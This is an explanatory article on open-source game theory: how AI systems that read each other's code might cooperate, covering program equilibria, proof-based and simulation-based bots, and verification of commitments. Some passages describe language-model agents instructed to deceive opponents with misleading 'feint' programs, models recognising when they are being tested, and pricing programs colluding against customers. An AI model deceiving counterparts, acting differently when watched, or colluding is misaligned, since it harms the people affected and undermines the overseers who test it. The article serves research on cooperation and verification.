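# Open-source game theory as a basis for cooperation among advanced AI systems

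## The argument that AI systems could cooperate by reading each other's code

Open-source game theory studies games among agents that can see each other's source code or inner workings. Ordinary game theory assumes that players know the rules and payoffs but cannot inspect each other's reasoning before choosing. In the 1980s a few theorists began to consider players who can, and found that they can sometimes cooperate where the usual theory predicts they will not. The field's present name refers to open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses the name for the whole area.

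The subject matters to people who work on AI because an AI system is a program, which its owner can hand over for inspection. Some researchers suggest that advanced AI systems could therefore read one another's code and cooperate in one-off dealings where people would not.

### The dilemma

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a research agenda for the game theory of advanced AI, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

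| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 4 points and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting is better by one point either way, so a player who cares only about these payoffs doesn't need to guess what the other will do. When both players reason this way, each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the one-shot version, the players meet only once, so neither has a future relationship to protect.

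Conitzer and Oesterheld also give a more everyday example. Two charitable funds each have a last $10,000 to allocate. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. Fund 1 values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units, and Fund 2 feels the same way about Town 2. Suppose neither fund cares about the other's streets. If both give to the climate, each values the result at 40,000 units, which is $20,000 at 2 units a dollar. If both clean their own streets, each values the result at only 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first values the result at 50,000 and the second at 20,000. Each fund does better by cleaning its own streets whatever the other does, so both clean their streets, though both would prefer that they both give to the climate.

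Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that even AI systems with human goals, rather than selfish ones, could fail to cooperate. They illustrate this with a version of the Traveler's Dilemma in which two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each agent picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the lower choice sets the quality of the whole service. People want that quality to be high. Each agent's score is the same quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for choosing the lower level or 2 if the levels tie. When both choose 7, each scores 7 + 2 = 9, but an agent that drops to 6 scores 6 + 4 = 10. From any tie above 0, an agent can gain one point in the same way by dropping one level. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each scores 2 and the service is worthless, even though an agent's score is never more than 4 points from the quality that people care about.

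Conitzer and Oesterheld describe these agents as "almost perfectly aligned", but a bonus of 4 on a scale of 7 is not small. The agents start lowering quality only if half the bonus exceeds one step in quality, so with steps of one unit, a bonus below 2 would leave both at 7. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that with enough quality levels to choose from, the agents can be arbitrarily close to perfect alignment and still end at the bottom. The example proves that aligning each system separately does not guarantee a good joint result, but it does not estimate how often real systems will meet in games like this. In a 2023 talk, also titled *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer gave a real case in which two sellers' pricing programs, each multiplying the other's price by a fixed factor, drove a biology book on Amazon to about $24 million. That case illustrates bad pricing rules more than good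 systems in a bad game.

### Why talk fails and a conditional commitment works

Talking doesn't help the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and broader agenda, explains that talk helps when players lack information or need to coordinate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each fears being the only one to turn up. If one says "stag", the other has a reason to hunt stag, and the first then has every reason to do so too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players already know everything about the game, and a player who promises to cooperate would still gain one point by defecting. The other player knows this and so has no reason to believe the promise.

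The players lack a way to commit themselves. Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments by who has to agree to them and whether they depend on anything. An agent can make a unilateral commitment alone, while a multilateral commitment, such as a legal contract, needs the consent of several parties. An unconditional commitment binds the agent to an action whatever happens, as when an invading army burns its boats. A conditional commitment binds the agent to an action if and only if the other party does something specified.

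Only a conditional commitment solves the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Alice commits to cooperate no matter what, Bob defects and gets 4. If she commits to cooperate if and only if Bob does, Bob gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates. In both cases, her commitment must be credible, meaning that Bob has good reason to believe she will carry it out.

Such commitments are hard for an agent to construct alone, and Dafoe and colleagues think this is probably because they bind the agent to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. One of their examples is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each participating US state promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states make the same promise. Together, these unilateral conditional commitments have the same effect as one multilateral agreement.

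The compact also avoids circularity, because each state's condition concerns what the others have signed, which anyone can check, rather than what they will do later. If Alice and Bob instead each promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both defect, so the promises alone do not settle what happens.

### Programs as commitments

A program can work like a signature of this kind. In a program game, each principal (the person or organisation that chooses a program to act on its behalf) submits a program that reads the other programs and then picks an action in an underlying game. Suppose Alice submits program *p* and Bob submits program *q*. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the principals collect the payoffs in the table above. If *p*(*q*) is the action *p* outputs after reading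 *q*, Alice's payoff is *u*(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)), where *u* is her payoff in the underlying game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no principal can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Language models can write the programs, as they did in the experiments of *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

This set-up moves the decision from the programs to the people behind them. Conitzer and Oesterheld see that as its main attraction, because they can use ordinary game theory to analyse which programs Alice and Bob should submit, and put off the harder question of how a program should predict another program that is trying to predict it. However, every program must stop and give an answer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement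 in its definition of the permitted programs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which introduced the term, meets it by using a small language without loops.

Tennenholtz took his main idea from John von Neumann's early work on computers. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can open and compare with other files. The simplest cooperative program only compares text. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects if it is not.

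If both principals submit that program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each principal gets 3. If Alice submits any other program, its text differs from Bob's, so Bob's program defects. Alice then gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 3, and the same holds for Bob, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The exact-copy program is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only with a copy of itself, which also cooperates.

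Conitzer and Oesterheld credit this program to R. P. McAfee in 1984, Howard in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), Ariel Rubinstein in 1998, and Tennenholtz.

The case for defection still holds against any fixed action, where defecting yields one point more. But in the program game, Bob's action depends on the program that Alice submits, so a principal who switches to defection loses the other side's cooperation in the same move. Code-reading does not make cooperation inevitable. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium of the program game, so two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. The exact-copy program is also fragile, since one stray space in either text turns cooperation into defection.

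### What the research agendas claim for code-reading

In their early agenda for cooperative AI, Dafoe and colleagues mention program equilibrium only once, in a passage about how well agents need to understand each other's behaviour. They group it with superrationality, the idea that similar reasoners should expect to choose alike, among the "more radically cooperative solution concepts", which require even more mutual understanding than a Nash equilibrium does.

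Dafoe and colleagues discuss reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts and hardware as ways agents might bind themselves. Their newer examples include smart contracts (agreements in the form of self-executing code), cryptographic protocols, trusted hardware, and tamper-proof recordings from the sensors of autonomous vehicles. A smart contract resembles a program game in that the parties can read its code before they rely on it, but it demands much less because they don't have to read each other's code.

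Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss code-reading in its own section, near the end of a list that starts with traditional methods and moves to ones that seem far-fetched for people but may suit AI. In their example, AI systems manage both of the charitable funds, and both systems are open-source because donors insist on transparency or because the funds want outsiders to find bugs. The systems are then transparent for reasons unrelated to the dilemma, and the funds could use that transparency to make each donation depend on the other.

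The paper acknowledges that the exact-copy program would be useless to two real funds, because they would run different code, with parts specific to their own causes. The approach also relies on rational designers and leaves open how an AI system should itself learn or reason its way to cooperation. In his talk, Conitzer called the idea "very theoretical and probably very brittle", but he also pointed to work on making it robust.

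The same paper covers other ways out of the dilemma, which are easily confused with code-reading. The best known is repeated play. Suppose the players meet indefinitely and value each round at a fraction γ of the round before. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now brings 4, followed by 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). With these payoffs, cooperation holds up if γ is at least one third. But this requires future rounds, which funds spending their last $10,000 and the parties to a nuclear war do not have.

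In disarmament, the two players take turns verifiably giving up options before the game is played, on a schedule that never gives either of them a reason to stop. With code-reading, every action stays available, and each program's choice depends on the other program.

The most closely related argument concerns an AI system that faces a copy of itself. The system might reason that the copy will choose whatever it chooses, and that it should therefore cooperate. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one should expect given that one performs it, favours cooperation, while causal decision theory, which considers only what the act causes, favours defection. The argument for the exact-copy program is similar, but it does not depend on settling this dispute. Bob's program reads Alice's and reacts to it, so her choice of program causes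 his to cooperate or defect. A causal decision theorist who expected Bob to submit the exact-copy program would therefore submit it too.

### The five premises

The argument that advanced AI systems could cooperate in this way, and that this would be a good thing, needs five premises:

1. Developers can make AI systems legible to each other.
2. The program that a system shows is the program that acts.
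3. Robust and unexploitable cooperative programs exist.
4. The parties will settle on a good equilibrium.
5. Cooperation among AI systems is good for everyone else it affects.

The exact-copy program establishes the third premise only if the word "robust" is removed. Its proof assumes the first two premises, since in the model each program receives the other's true source code, and that code is what runs. The fourth premise is a further assumption because program games have many equilibria, some of them bad. The fifth concerns people outside the game. As Conitzer and Oesterheld point out in a footnote, we generally want firms to compete on price, and two pricing programs that learned to cooperate would be colluding against their customers.

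### How different are people?

The argument also holds that AI systems could be open with each other in a way that humans cannot. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states firmly that only programs, by exchanging their source code, can achieve complete openness. People have to rely on tone of voice, body language and facial expression, and on costlier devices such as contracts, treaties and audits. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, write that classical game theory assumes players have private thoughts that determine their actions, whereas a running AI system can in principle leave a perfect log of every internal state.

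Critch and Krueger treat people as partly transparent to one another. In one of their hypothetical examples, Alice reads Bob's body language so well that she would notice if he started planning to deceive her. In another, two nations spy on each other so heavily that news of an embargo leaks before it begins. They call this condition "translucency", a term from the game theorists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, who think it is more realistic than assuming that people are opaque.

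Critch, Dennis and Russell intend their theory to cover institutions as well as software, and they note that one company can already read another's bylaws. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and government constitutions as programs, along with code and the weights of AI models. A shop that advertises that it will match any competitor's price has published something much like a conditional program.

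Not all AI systems are fully transparent. Duclaux and colleagues distinguish full transparency, in which each program sees the other's exact code, from partial transparency, in which it gets only some evidence about that code. For example, an outsider may be able to question a deployed model without seeing its weights, or may know only which company built it. In their formal version, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs that its opponent might be. If the distribution always puts all its weight on the true program, the result is the ordinary program game. If the distribution is the same whatever program the opponent submits, the result is the original Prisoner's Dilemma. All other cases fall between these two, and they can include people and companies as well as AI systems.

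So "out of reach for humans" is too strong, and the difference looks like one of degree, though it may be large. Directors can ignore their company's bylaws, and the theorems of Critch and colleagues apply only where each institution can see the other's true operating procedures, which a published rulebook may not contain. The program game has no such gap, because the opponent reads the same text that the computer runs. Whether AI systems would have this advantage over a well-documented company depends mostly on the second premise.

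## How different programs can cooperate without being exploited

If the first two premises hold, each program receives the code the other will actually run. The third premise requires a program that cooperates with many differently written programs without being exploitable. The exact-copy program is unexploitable, but it cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

An obvious fix is to judge the other program by what it does rather than by how its code is written. Bob's program could run Alice's and copy the result. But if Alice's program works the same way, it starts by running Bob's, which starts by running Alice's, and neither ever gives an answer. Researchers have found two ways to avoid this loop. A program can prove something about its opponent without running it, or it can decide at random whether to run its opponent or answer immediately.

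### Proof instead of simulation

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot may search for a proof forever, so it violates the requirement that every program must stop.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", stops because Critch and colleagues limit its search to strings of at most *k* characters. It checks whether each string is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are written in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can express facts about programs because every program can be encoded as a number.

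If *k* is big enough, DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because that program's cooperation has a short proof. It defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that such a program cooperates.

DupocBot also cooperates with a copy of itself, but this is harder to show. When Critch and colleagues put the case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% expected defection after five minutes of discussion. Most thought that the first copy would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves something, and so on without end, which no finite proof could do. But a finite proof does exist. Let *p* be the statement "DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy."

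1. Suppose *p* has a proof of at most *k* characters. Both copies search every string of that length, so both find the proof and cooperate, which makes *p* true.
2. Step 1 uses nothing except the program's code, so the formal system can reproduce it. The system can therefore prove "if *p* has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that a system that can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p*" can also prove *p*. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, established a version for proofs of limited length. It implies that *p* has a proof of at most *k* characters whenever *k* is above some threshold.
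4. Both copies find that proof and cooperate.

The argument depends mainly on step 3, which has the form "If *p* is provable, then *p*." A consistent system can't prove this for every *p*, even though it sounds like a truism, because by Löb's theorem the system would then prove everything, including contradictions. The system can prove it here only because the programs act on the proofs they find.

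The theorem rests on a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, then the two programs cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that the sentence has one. From the sentence and the fact that it has a proof, the system can prove that the programs cooperate, and the programs then find this proof and cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, the programs cooperate. This is what the sentence states, so the reasoning proves the sentence, and the programs cooperate. The self-reference replaces the infinite regress of proofs about proofs. The length of the proof grows much more slowly than *k*, so for large enough *k* the proof fits within the limit.

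DupocBot cannot be exploited as long as the formal system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. DupocBot cooperates only after it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and in a sound system such a proof guarantees that the opponent will. If Bob submits DupocBot, Alice therefore cannot get the 4 points for defecting against a cooperator. The most she can get is 3, which she gets by submitting DupocBot herself, so two DupocBots form a program equilibrium.

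Alice doesn't need to submit a copy, however, as long as a proof of at most *k* characters can show that her program cooperates. Critch and colleagues see this requirement as an advantage because it gives designers a reason to write code that others can analyse. It is also the method's main practical weakness, because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

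The search is also slow, since checking every string takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the right proof comes first on the list, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. But designers would then need a good idea of which proof to try, and nobody knows how long that proof has to be. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for *k* as an open problem.

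### Simulation with a way out

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposes the ε-grounded FairBot, a program that needs no formal logic. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and copies its action.

If both principals submit this program, Alice's will probably simulate Bob's, which will probably simulate Alice's, and so on. But each program in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating anything, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates, and each program before it copies the move of the one it simulated, so they all cooperate. With ε = 0.01, the chain has an average of 1/ε = 100 program runs, counting the first. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here, the earlier rounds happen only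 in simulation.

To see whether defecting against it pays, suppose an opponent cooperates with probability *a*. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability *b* = ε + (1 − ε)*a*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player starts from 1 point, loses 1 by cooperating and gains 3 if the other cooperates, so the opponent expects 1 − *a* + 3*b*. Substituting for *b* gives

1 + 3ε + *a*(2 − 3ε).

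This rises with *a* whenever ε is below 2/3, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 3. With ε = 0.01, an opponent that always defects earns only 1.03.

Strictly speaking, the ε-grounded FairBot is not unexploitable, since it sometimes cooperates with a defector. The designer can make this loss as small as they like, but at the price of longer chains:

| ε | Average runs in a chain | Payoff to an opponent that always defects | Payoff to the FairBot's principal |
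|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If each run requires a large AI model to work through a problem, 100 runs could use more computing power than the cooperation is worth. A designer might then choose a larger ε to reduce the number of runs, since cooperation remains the opponent's best reply for ε up to 2/3. The program's big advantage over DupocBot is that it can run code nobody understands.

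Two designers might choose different methods. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) proves that DupocBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other, and that neither principal can gain by switching programs. The FairBot cooperates whenever DupocBot does, either at random or by copying it. A proof that the FairBot cooperates would therefore make DupocBot cooperate, and so make the FairBot cooperate, which is the self-fulfilling pattern that Löb's theorem needs. This result is probably the best evidence for the word "robust" in the third premise, because the two programs share neither code nor method. However, the proof ignores the limit on proof length and covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma.

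### More players and other games

Simulation works less well with three players. If each program simulates both opponents, each simulated opponent runs two more simulations, and the number of runs grows exponentially. With ε = 0.01, the process would finish only about 1% of the time.

Cooper and colleagues make sure the simulations end by having each program first draw a random number of steps. Each program then runs the others with altered random numbers that put them at earlier steps, so the simulations must eventually run out of steps. The programs also need to store their results, because otherwise the expected running time is infinite.

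If all the programs can read a shared source of random numbers, this method can sustain almost every outcome that programs can sustain by comparing text. Tennenholtz proved that text comparison can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least what they could secure if everyone else tried to hurt them. Cooper and colleagues prove the same for their programs, except that each player must get strictly more than that minimum.

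Simulation is not enough without shared random numbers. One example involves three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone takes 14, drops the rest in the sea and leaves the others with nothing. Any two pirates can prevent this by both hiring lawyers, and then everyone gets 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects at random three quarters of the time. The other two programs simulate it using their own private random numbers, so each can respond at most three quarters of the time. They can't coordinate their responses, so both lawyers turn up in only 9/16 of cases. The first pirate then averages 10.75 pieces, which beats the 10 from cooperating. The other punishment, defecting in return, doesn't hold the average down to 10 either. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that learn about each other only by simulation can sustain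 full cooperation in this game without shared random numbers, at least if they can't punish by refusing to halt.

So groups of AI systems may need a shared source of random numbers, which seems a modest requirement for systems that already exchange their code.

Simulation also raises a puzzle for the program being simulated. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate it with the trust game. The first player can send $10 to the second, and the money triples on the way. The second player can then return any amount, such as $15. Ordinarily the second player has no reason to return anything, so the first has no reason to send anything. But suppose the first player can simulate the second, an AI system, before deciding. When the AI system receives $30, it cannot tell whether it is in the simulation, where returning money persuades the first player to send the real $10, or in the real game, where it does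 better to keep everything. To decide, it needs a probability that it is being simulated, and philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities.

The puzzle is easier from the designers' side, and the number of simulations matters. In a version from Cooper and colleagues, the first player has $3, which doubles to $6 if sent, and the second player either returns $4 or keeps all $6. Suppose the first player sends the money only if a single simulation of the second player returns the $4. A second player who always returns the $4 gets $2, but one who keeps everything a quarter of the time averages $2.25. If the first player instead requires two independent simulations to return the $4, the second player earns the most by always returning it.

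### Why intuition is a poor guide

CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions swapped. It cooperates unless it finds a proof, within *k* characters, that its opponent defects. If the proof system is sound, CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it, so it looks like the friendlier of the two. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates if the limit is 10 characters, because no proof is that short, but it finds a proof and defects if the limit is a billion characters (about 200,000 pages).

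Critch and colleagues prove that two CupodBots defect against each other when *k* is large, although one might expect them to find no proof of defection and therefore cooperate. If there is a short proof that CupodBot defects against its copy, CupodBot defects. The formal system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Two CupodBots get 1 point each, while two DupocBots get 3 each.

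Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could have the same problem. Two organisations might cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal. If they become transparent to each other, each could expect the other to defect, and so defect itself. They therefore suggest that organisations adopt DupocBot-like policies before becoming transparent. This is an analogy rather than a theorem about organisations, but it counts against the idea that more transparency always helps.

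Specialists get these cases wrong too. In an exercise they mark as easy, Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect", and they state that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved that it defects against every program once *k* is large enough. If the program finds a proof of the conditional, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false. In logic, a conditional with a false first half is true, so a proof of this conditional guarantees that it is true, whatever the opponent does.

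### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. Each program is the other with cooperation and defection swapped, but this does not prove that they do opposite things, because the proof system in the original set-up does not treat the two actions symmetrically. Swapping the actions throughout a proof might not give another valid proof of the same length.

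Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by building a proof system that has this symmetry. The system has one symbol for cooperation, another for defection, and an axiom that one equals 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout any valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot's search succeeds if and only if CupodBot's mirrored search succeeds, so the two programs choose opposite actions. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it can't cooperate while CupodBot defects. Therefore, for every *k*, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

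Both proof searches fail, so each program takes its default action. DupocBot's principal gets 4 and CupodBot's gets 0, which shows that an unexploitable program can still exploit others. The theorem applies to this particular proof system, and the argument would not work as it stands for a system that treats the two actions differently.

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the formalisation, which has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the formal system can verify one of its own proofs with a second proof whose length is proportional to the first. In the formalisation, Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a weaker bound, in which the length of the second proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the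 length of the first, and show that this is still enough for two DupocBots to cooperate.

Some pairings remain undecided. One is DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if it finds none. CupodTrollBot therefore cooperates with DupocBot. But to cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of at most *k* characters that CupodTrollBot's search, which also covers proofs of up to *k* characters, fails. Showing that a search succeeds only requires producing the proof it finds, but showing that it fails requires ruling out every candidate, which may take more than *k* characters.

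Duclaux and colleagues trace these cases to an open question in logic about how long a proof must be to show that the system has no contradiction of length *n* or less. Logicians know that the proof's length must be at least some small power of *n*, but not whether about *n* symbols are enough. If more are needed, DupocBot defects against CupodTrollBot even though CupodTrollBot cooperates with it.

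The same question affects PrudentBot, which Bárász and colleagues designed to avoid cooperating with programs that cooperate with everyone. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. With no limit on proof length, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that when proof length is limited, both results depend on the open question.

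### Choosing a program and being one

These theorems show which programs Alice and Bob should submit, but Conitzer and Oesterheld also want a theory of how an AI system should reason. A system that predicts its opponent's action and then picks the best reply will defect. In the experiments they cite, standard learning algorithms also settled on mutual defection, even in program games. Conitzer and Oesterheld would like a system that could learn on its own to act like the ε-grounded FairBot.

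Critch and colleagues are more hopeful that their results will extend to general reasoners. Their argument requires a system that can represent numbers and programs, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and how much computation they take. They expect highly general AI systems to have these abilities. They also describe a probabilistic version of DupocBot, which cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. For large *k*, two copies with *q* = 0.95 both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

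That version still needs a proof, and a system facing unfamiliar code may have only partial evidence. Levine suggests that the system could use logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. This would give it a principled estimate of how likely its opponent is to cooperate, but Levine does not prove that two such systems would cooperate.

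## Whether real AI systems can be read and verified

The proofs so far assume the first two premises, that developers can make AI systems legible to each other and that the program shown is the program that acts. With real AI systems, "reading the code" must therefore meet three demands. The first premise requires access to the program and the ability to predict what it will do, and the second requires assurance that this program will be the one that acts. Suppose Alice sends Bob a file and tells him that it will act for her. Bob has access to the file, but he may be unable to predict what it will do. Even if he can, he has no assurance that Alice will run it unmodified and act on its output.

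### Why access to weights is not enough

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers called weights. Some developers publish their models' weights, so access is sometimes easy, but predicting a model's behaviour from its weights is much harder. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why one network cannot usefully take another's weights as input.

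It is hard for one neural network to decide whether to cooperate with another by reading its weights, for two reasons. First, a network that takes in all of another's weights has to be very large, and if the other must read it in return, that one has to grow too, and so on. Second, very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, reorders its weights but doesn't change what it does. Networks trained from different random starting points can also behave alike while their weights look unrelated. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect in both cases.

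Ordinary code can be just as hard to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. Tangled code would also prevent DupocBot from finding a proof.

If Bob uses the ε-grounded FairBot, he only needs to be able to run Alice's system, not understand it. But his trial run predicts the real decision only if the system receives the same input both times or cannot tell the two inputs apart. Duclaux and colleagues point out that, in testing generally, if Bob sees only how a system behaves on a set of test inputs, Alice can change its behaviour on every other input without his noticing. They connect this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI models to recognise that someone is testing them.

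### Short programs that language models read and write

An AI system that nobody can read could still write a short program that others can read, and let that program make its decisions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can read and write such programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

The reading test used 239 Python programs from a public library of strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same players meet for several rounds. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. A second version of the test removed the comments and replaced the class names, and a third replaced every name with a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original programs, 88.0% on the second version and 84.2% on the third, so it was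 mostly following the logic rather than the names. The models did worse on programs that make random choices.

Newer models would probably score higher than these 2025 ones. However, the test is easier than a program game, because the models only have to work out how a program treats one very simple opponent, whereas Bob needs to know how Alice's program will treat his own. That may depend on how her program interprets his code.

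For the writing test, the researchers had agents built on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds each. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. The agents played the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for collecting a coin of their own colour and loses 2 points whenever the opponent collects one.

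Some agents were told simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to deceive where it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the resulting programs. The agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they made much use of feints, which are programs that seem designed mainly to mislead the opponent. They did not score much higher than their opponents. Still, better assurance that an agent runs the program it shows cannot fix the problem of feints, because the misleading program really is the one that runs.

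The experiment is weaker evidence about one-shot cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards variants of tit for tat, which depend on repeated play.

Lin and colleagues had o4-mini read the other player's code, write the best program it could in response, and revise that program after trial runs. In three small games where both players receive the same payoff, the programs reached the best joint result almost immediately. In a foraging task, where two agents must collect each piece of food together, results were unstable and worsened in the later stages. Because these games give players no reason to defect or misrepresent their code, they test whether a model can use another's program, but not whether it can do so safely.

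Glass argues that if a program only passes the opponent's code to an AI model for analysis, the players might as well publish their strategies in ordinary prose. In his game, one player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally with the other or keeps all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' prose strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Glass wrote nine strategies, about 500 words in total, and ran all 81 pairings. The winner was Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always keeps everything came last.

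Other models mostly read the strategies the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78, although a fallback model made eight of Fable's decisions after Fable's safety filters refused them. But two copies of Mirror cooperate partly because of how the judge reads them, since both sharing and taking are consistent with Mirror's text when it meets a copy of itself. DupocBot escapes this circularity through Löb's theorem, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that a strategy based on reciprocity should resolve to sharing.

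All three experiments are encouraging about short programs and strategies, but they leave open whether anyone can predict the language models themselves. In each experiment, the researchers' set-up ran the submitted program or strategy, so no player could show one and follow another. Outside an experiment, a model that wrote a cooperative program could later write a different one, as the Kimi K2 agents did at every stage.

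### Whether the program shown is the program that acts

Research on cooperative AI often assumes that agents can credibly commit to running particular code. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) questions whether this is realistic and looks to cryptography for ways to make such commitments credible. Dafoe and colleagues list trusted hardware, cryptographic protocols and smart contracts, each of which would give Bob a different kind of assurance.

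Trusted hardware can identify the program running on a machine. A chip runs the program in a protected area and signs a statement containing the program's digital fingerprint. Bob can compare this with the fingerprint of the file Alice sent him. He has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume nobody has tampered with the chip. Even then, he knows only which program is running on that chip. Alice could ignore its output or let another machine make the decision.

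With a cryptographic proof of computation, Alice can show that a particular program turned a particular input into a particular output. A zero-knowledge proof lets her do this without revealing the program, which matters if its weights are a trade secret. Bob no longer has to trust a chip manufacturer, but producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the program. The proof also covers only the calculation, so Alice can still defect after proving that the program's output was "cooperate".

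A smart contract can carry out the decision as well as calculate it. If both parties deposit money in one, its code pays the money out when the agreed conditions hold, and neither party can stop it. The two charitable funds could use one to hold both $10,000 donations and send them to the climate project only if both funds had signed up.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes software tools such as smart contracts as more promising in the short term than legal contracts, because it is unclear how reliably AI agents would respond to legal or social pressure. But a smart contract needs a reliable digital source for any outside fact it depends on. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of AI agents that run AI companies and promise not to build systems above some level of capability without adequate safeguards, as long as others do the same. A smart contract could hold a deposit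 from each company, but someone would have to inspect the companies and report truthfully what they were training.

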